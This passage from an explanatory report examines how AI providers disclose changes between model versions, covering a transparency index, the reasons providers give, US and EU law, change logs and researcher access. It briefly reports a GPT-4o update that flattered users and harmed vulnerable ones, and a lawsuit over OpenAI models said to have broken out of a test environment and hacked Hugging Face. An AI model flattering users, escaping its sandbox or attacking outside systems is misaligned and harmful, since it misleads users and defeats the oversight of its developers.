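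The table compares six companies on the versioning indicator and on three groups of indicators. "Release" includes change logs, versioning and the numerical precision at which the company serves the model. "Model information" covers the model's architecture and any earlier model it was built from, and "risks" covers safety testing. The last three columns show the percentage of available points each company earned in each group.

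| Company and model | Versioning protocol | Release | Model information | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | yes | 63 | 0 | 60 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | yes | 75 | 25 | 60 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | yes | 88 | 0 | 20 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | no | 50 | 75 | 20 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | no | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | no | 63 | 75 | 20 |

Meta and DeepSeek publish their models' weights, which also reveals the architecture. An outsider who has saved the weights of two versions can compare them without the company's help. Customers who use a hosted copy can't, so the missing protocol matters more to them. Google gives the best explanation of how it releases its models but scores no points for information about the models themselves.

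These scores partly reflect how much effort went into gathering and reporting information. OpenAI, Google and Meta prepared their own reports, while the index team compiled reports for Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek from public documents. Companies could then reply, which raised scores by almost ten points on average. Public information is also scattered. For the six companies that didn't submit a report, an AI agent found information the human team had missed on an average of 13 indicators, and missed information the team had found on eight.

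None of the 13 companies disclosed how much of its test data also appeared in its training data, so outsiders can't tell how much a newer version gained from contamination. Only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat all their capability tests. OpenAI pointed to *simple-evals* and another public collection, but the index team found that these didn't cover every test OpenAI had reported. OpenAI also didn't disclose the numerical precision at which it serves o3.

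The index gave OpenAI no points for describing o3's training stages. OpenAI had offered a sentence from its launch materials about using ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning. The index would have accepted a plain statement of each stage's purpose, such as making the model less harmful, which would have revealed very little to rivals.

### Reasons that providers give

In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it withheld the architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method because of competition and the safety implications of such models.

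Competition is a good reason to keep a training recipe secret, because a rival could save time and money by learning which settings work, such as the weight of each reward signal. But a rival can't copy much from knowing that a version lost four points on GPQA, and it can find that out by buying access and running the test. Fear of copying is therefore a much better explanation for why providers don't describe training changes than for why they leave out regressions.

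The safety argument for withholding information also depends on the level of detail. A list of prompts that now get past a model's refusals would help attackers much more than a lower average score for a whole category, and OpenAI published results of the latter kind for GPT-5.1. According to Wan and colleagues, Anthropic and Google cited security as a reason for withholding some other information, yet both described how they protect their weights from theft, information that is at least as sensitive.

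One company that declined to take part in the index said its team was too busy, which is plausible, since the report covers 100 questions and participants had four to six weeks to complete it. Another said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for a company that sells to businesses, although the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can answer nearly all these questions and stay in business. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic could do the same. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and a company that has spent far more on a model has more to lose if a rival copies it.

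### Reasons that critics infer

It is mostly outside observers who say that legal risk keeps providers from disclosing more. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and they note that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Disclosure scores are consistent with this, since companies earned only 15% of the points for describing the properties of their data, the lowest share of any major group. If a new version uses fresher text, a provider that fears being sued has a reason not to say where the text came from. But that fear hardly explains why a provider wouldn't disclose a new reward signal or a lower reasoning effort.

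They also infer that companies publish results that help them sell. Twelve of the 13 companies reported tests of their models' abilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. A good coding score attracts customers, while a published risk could be used as evidence in a lawsuit. By the same logic, a provider would rather announce a gain on one benchmark than a loss on another. The index can't show what the companies intended, though, and the lower figure for risks may partly reflect less testing.

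A small version number, or no new number, may also reduce scrutiny. If outsiders expect a system card with every major release, a provider can avoid that work by calling a release minor. OpenAI says that it describes its safety testing in system cards "for big new launches", and it didn't announce the April 2025 update of GPT-4o because it expected the change to be subtle. OpenAI misjudged the update's effects, but there is no evidence that it chose a name to avoid attention. It published a system card addendum for GPT-5.1 despite the small version number. But the size of a launch is a poor guide to how much behaviour changes, as the October 2025 update of GPT-5 Instant showed.

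Providers can argue that fully testing every small update would delay fixes. If OpenAI had been required to run and document a complete set of tests before correcting GPT-4o's system prompt in April 2025, users would have had the flattering version for longer. This is a strong reason to release urgent fixes before full testing, but not to leave them unannounced. OpenAI could have published a two-sentence notice the same night and the test results a week later. The argument doesn't apply to planned updates, which aren't urgent and which providers already test before release.

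### When the provider does not know the cause

Some silence is simply ignorance. OpenAI wrote of the April 2025 update only that each of the combined changes "may have played a part". To find out for certain, it would have to train the model again with different combinations of changes. With n changes, the number of possible versions is

2ⁿ

The three changes OpenAI named can be combined in eight ways, from the old model with none of them to the released model with all three. Those two models already existed, so testing every combination would have taken six more training runs. Ten changes would give 1,024 combinations, and no company would train that many models just to document a release.

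A company can use fewer runs by leaving out one change at a time, which takes ten extra runs for ten changes. But the results can be misleading when two changes do harm only in combination. In the earlier example with invented reward weights, leaving out either change would have stopped the flattery, so a company that tried only one of these runs could easily blame that change alone.

A provider can report a change in a model's behavior without knowing the cause. OpenAI listed GPT-5.1's regressions without explaining them. By contrast, when researchers suspected changes on some hosting companies' endpoints, the companies declined to explain them.

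### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), and its stricter duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

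The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Providers of such models have additional duties, which they can meet by following a voluntary Code of Practice.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a new report | A new or "substantially modified" model | The same | Under the Code, a change that undermines the earlier risk assessment |
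| Who can read it | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary if the risks require one |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The two American laws don't define their most important term, a "substantially modified" model. California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a transparency report before or at the release of such a model. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The company can therefore set its own threshold, but it must state that threshold publicly and follow it.

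If each company writes its own rule for which changes to report, the rule can cover a short round of post-training that changes a model's behaviour a great deal. A fixed limit, such as a percentage of the original training compute, would miss that change. But two companies could make the same change and only one would have to report it, and a vague enough rule would make it hard to prove that a company had broken it.

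Post-training can bring a model under the law. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) adds the compute used in all later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run. If a developer trains a base model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the updated model is a frontier model although the base model was not. A new system prompt or a lower default effort setting adds nothing to the total.

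A report doesn't have to describe what changed. It must include the developer's website and a way to contact it, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report if it includes all this.

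New York's text defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The flattering version of GPT-4o probably would not have met this definition, nor would the drop in GPT-4o's mathematics scores in November 2024.

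The EU's Code covers a broader range of changes. Companies that sign it promise to update their report to the AI Office when a model's abilities or tendencies change materially, and the Code lists further post-training, new tools and more computation per answer as examples. A large increase in reasoning effort could require an updated report even if the weights stay the same. If the change is deliberate, the company must finish the updated report before release. The AI Act separately requires providers to keep their technical documentation up to date, but most of it goes to regulators on request and to businesses that build on the model.

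Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the Code scored slightly higher on the index. Most of the difference came from areas such as usage policies, so the higher scores are not evidence that signatories disclose more about changes between versions.

### Who sees the reports, and who enforces the rules

Much of what developers must report stays confidential. In California, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), officials can share incident reports with the legislature, the governor and federal agencies, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. New York requires incident reports within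 72 hours and also keeps them confidential. From 2028, its new AI office will publish a yearly report with anonymous totals.

Developers can also redact their public reports to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could later check whether a redaction was justified, but an ordinary reader can't.

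SB 53 has already led to one public accusation about a new release. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported in September that the watchdog group Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. The law requires companies to keep such promises if they make them in their frameworks. However, Midas Project is a private group, and only the state's attorney general can bring a case for noncompliance.

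The attorney general, Rob Bonta, did sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but over a July incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, based on how OpenAI tested and monitored its models. Companies may learn a lot from the case about their duties during testing, but probably little about when an update counts as a substantial modification.

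New York is preparing to enforce its law. Its attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November, and large developers must register with the state by 1 January. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new centre at Binghamton University will evaluate AI systems independently and help review companies' safety frameworks. Illinois's SB 315, also due to take effect at the start of 2027, goes further by adding independent audits of whether companies comply. An auditor with access to internal records could check whether a company had applied its definition of a substantial modification consistently, which outsiders can't do from a system card.

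### Better change logs

After April 2025, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to the models in ChatGPT and to explain their known limitations. This goes further than the transparency index, where a company can earn the point for its change log by listing only improvements. The index could match OpenAI's promise by giving the point only to change logs that also report what got worse, or that state which tests the company ran and that no score fell.

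A useful entry would give the exact version name, the date of the change and the part of the system that changed, such as the weights, the system prompt, the default effort or the serving software. It would list scores before and after the change, including any that fell, and could give the cause if the company knows it. If OpenAI had published such an entry for GPT-4o in November 2024, developers would have learned from it on the day of release that the mathematics score was lower.

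Providers could object that they change their serving software constantly, that most of these changes make no measurable difference, and that a log with hundreds of trivial entries would be little more useful than no log. They could set a threshold in advance, such as logging only changes that move a score on a fixed set of tests by more than chance would explain. But Anthropic's tests missed the Claude Code bug, so a log based only on test results would have left it out. It is safer to log every deliberate change to weights, prompts and default settings, and to apply the threshold to the rest.

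In its statement on SB 53, Anthropic proposed a similar rule for system cards, under which companies would update them when they substantially modify a model. The standards would be flexible and lightweight, and would apply only to the largest developers. This limits the cost for small companies but, as with the state laws, somebody still has to decide what "substantially" means.

### Keeping old versions available

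A dated snapshot lets developers and researchers decide when to switch versions. OpenAI told the index team that it doesn't change a pinned version in ways that affect its output, which goes further than Anthropic's promise about weights and configuration.

But providers eventually remove snapshots. In 2025 OpenAI promised three months' notice before removing one. It now promises six, which is still short for research that has to pass peer review. Keeping every version available for years would be expensive, though, because even a rarely used model needs chips to run on.

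Safety is another objection to keeping old snapshots available, because they retain faults such as GPT-4o's harmful replies to vulnerable users. A provider could meet both objections by withdrawing old versions from general use and running them on certain days for approved researchers. That would let researchers repeat a benchmark, but it wouldn't help a company whose product depends on the old version.

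### Access for researchers

Independent tests would matter less if providers reported every regression, but outsiders would still need to check the reports. Five of the 13 companies in the index, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, got a point for explaining how researchers can obtain free API credits. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in credits per researcher and reviews applications every three months, according to Stanford CRFM. It didn't get the point because it had not published its selection criteria or said when applicants would get a decision.

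That $1,000 would cover a year of hourly checks on three endpoints, using 100 algebra questions per check, since each endpoint would cost about $332 at the prices Chauvin and colleagues assumed. It would not cover a detailed comparison like Xu and Wu's, which needed 135,000 answers. If each answer took 1,000 tokens at $12 per million, the output alone would cost $1,620. Applications are also reviewed in rounds, so an update as short-lived as the flattering version of GPT-4o may be gone before the next one.

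Early access would let outsiders find regressions before users do. OpenAI gave several outside groups, including METR and the British and American government institutes, early versions of o3 and the final release candidates.

Providers have reasons to limit such access. Every additional tester increases the risk of a leak, and a model with dangerous abilities may not yet have its safeguards. But if the provider chooses the testers and controls what they publish, readers can't tell whether it has held back bad results. OpenAI did not disclose the terms of its agreements for o3. The index's example answer describes a better arrangement, in which METR decides whether and what to publish, the company sees the results first, and neither pays the other.
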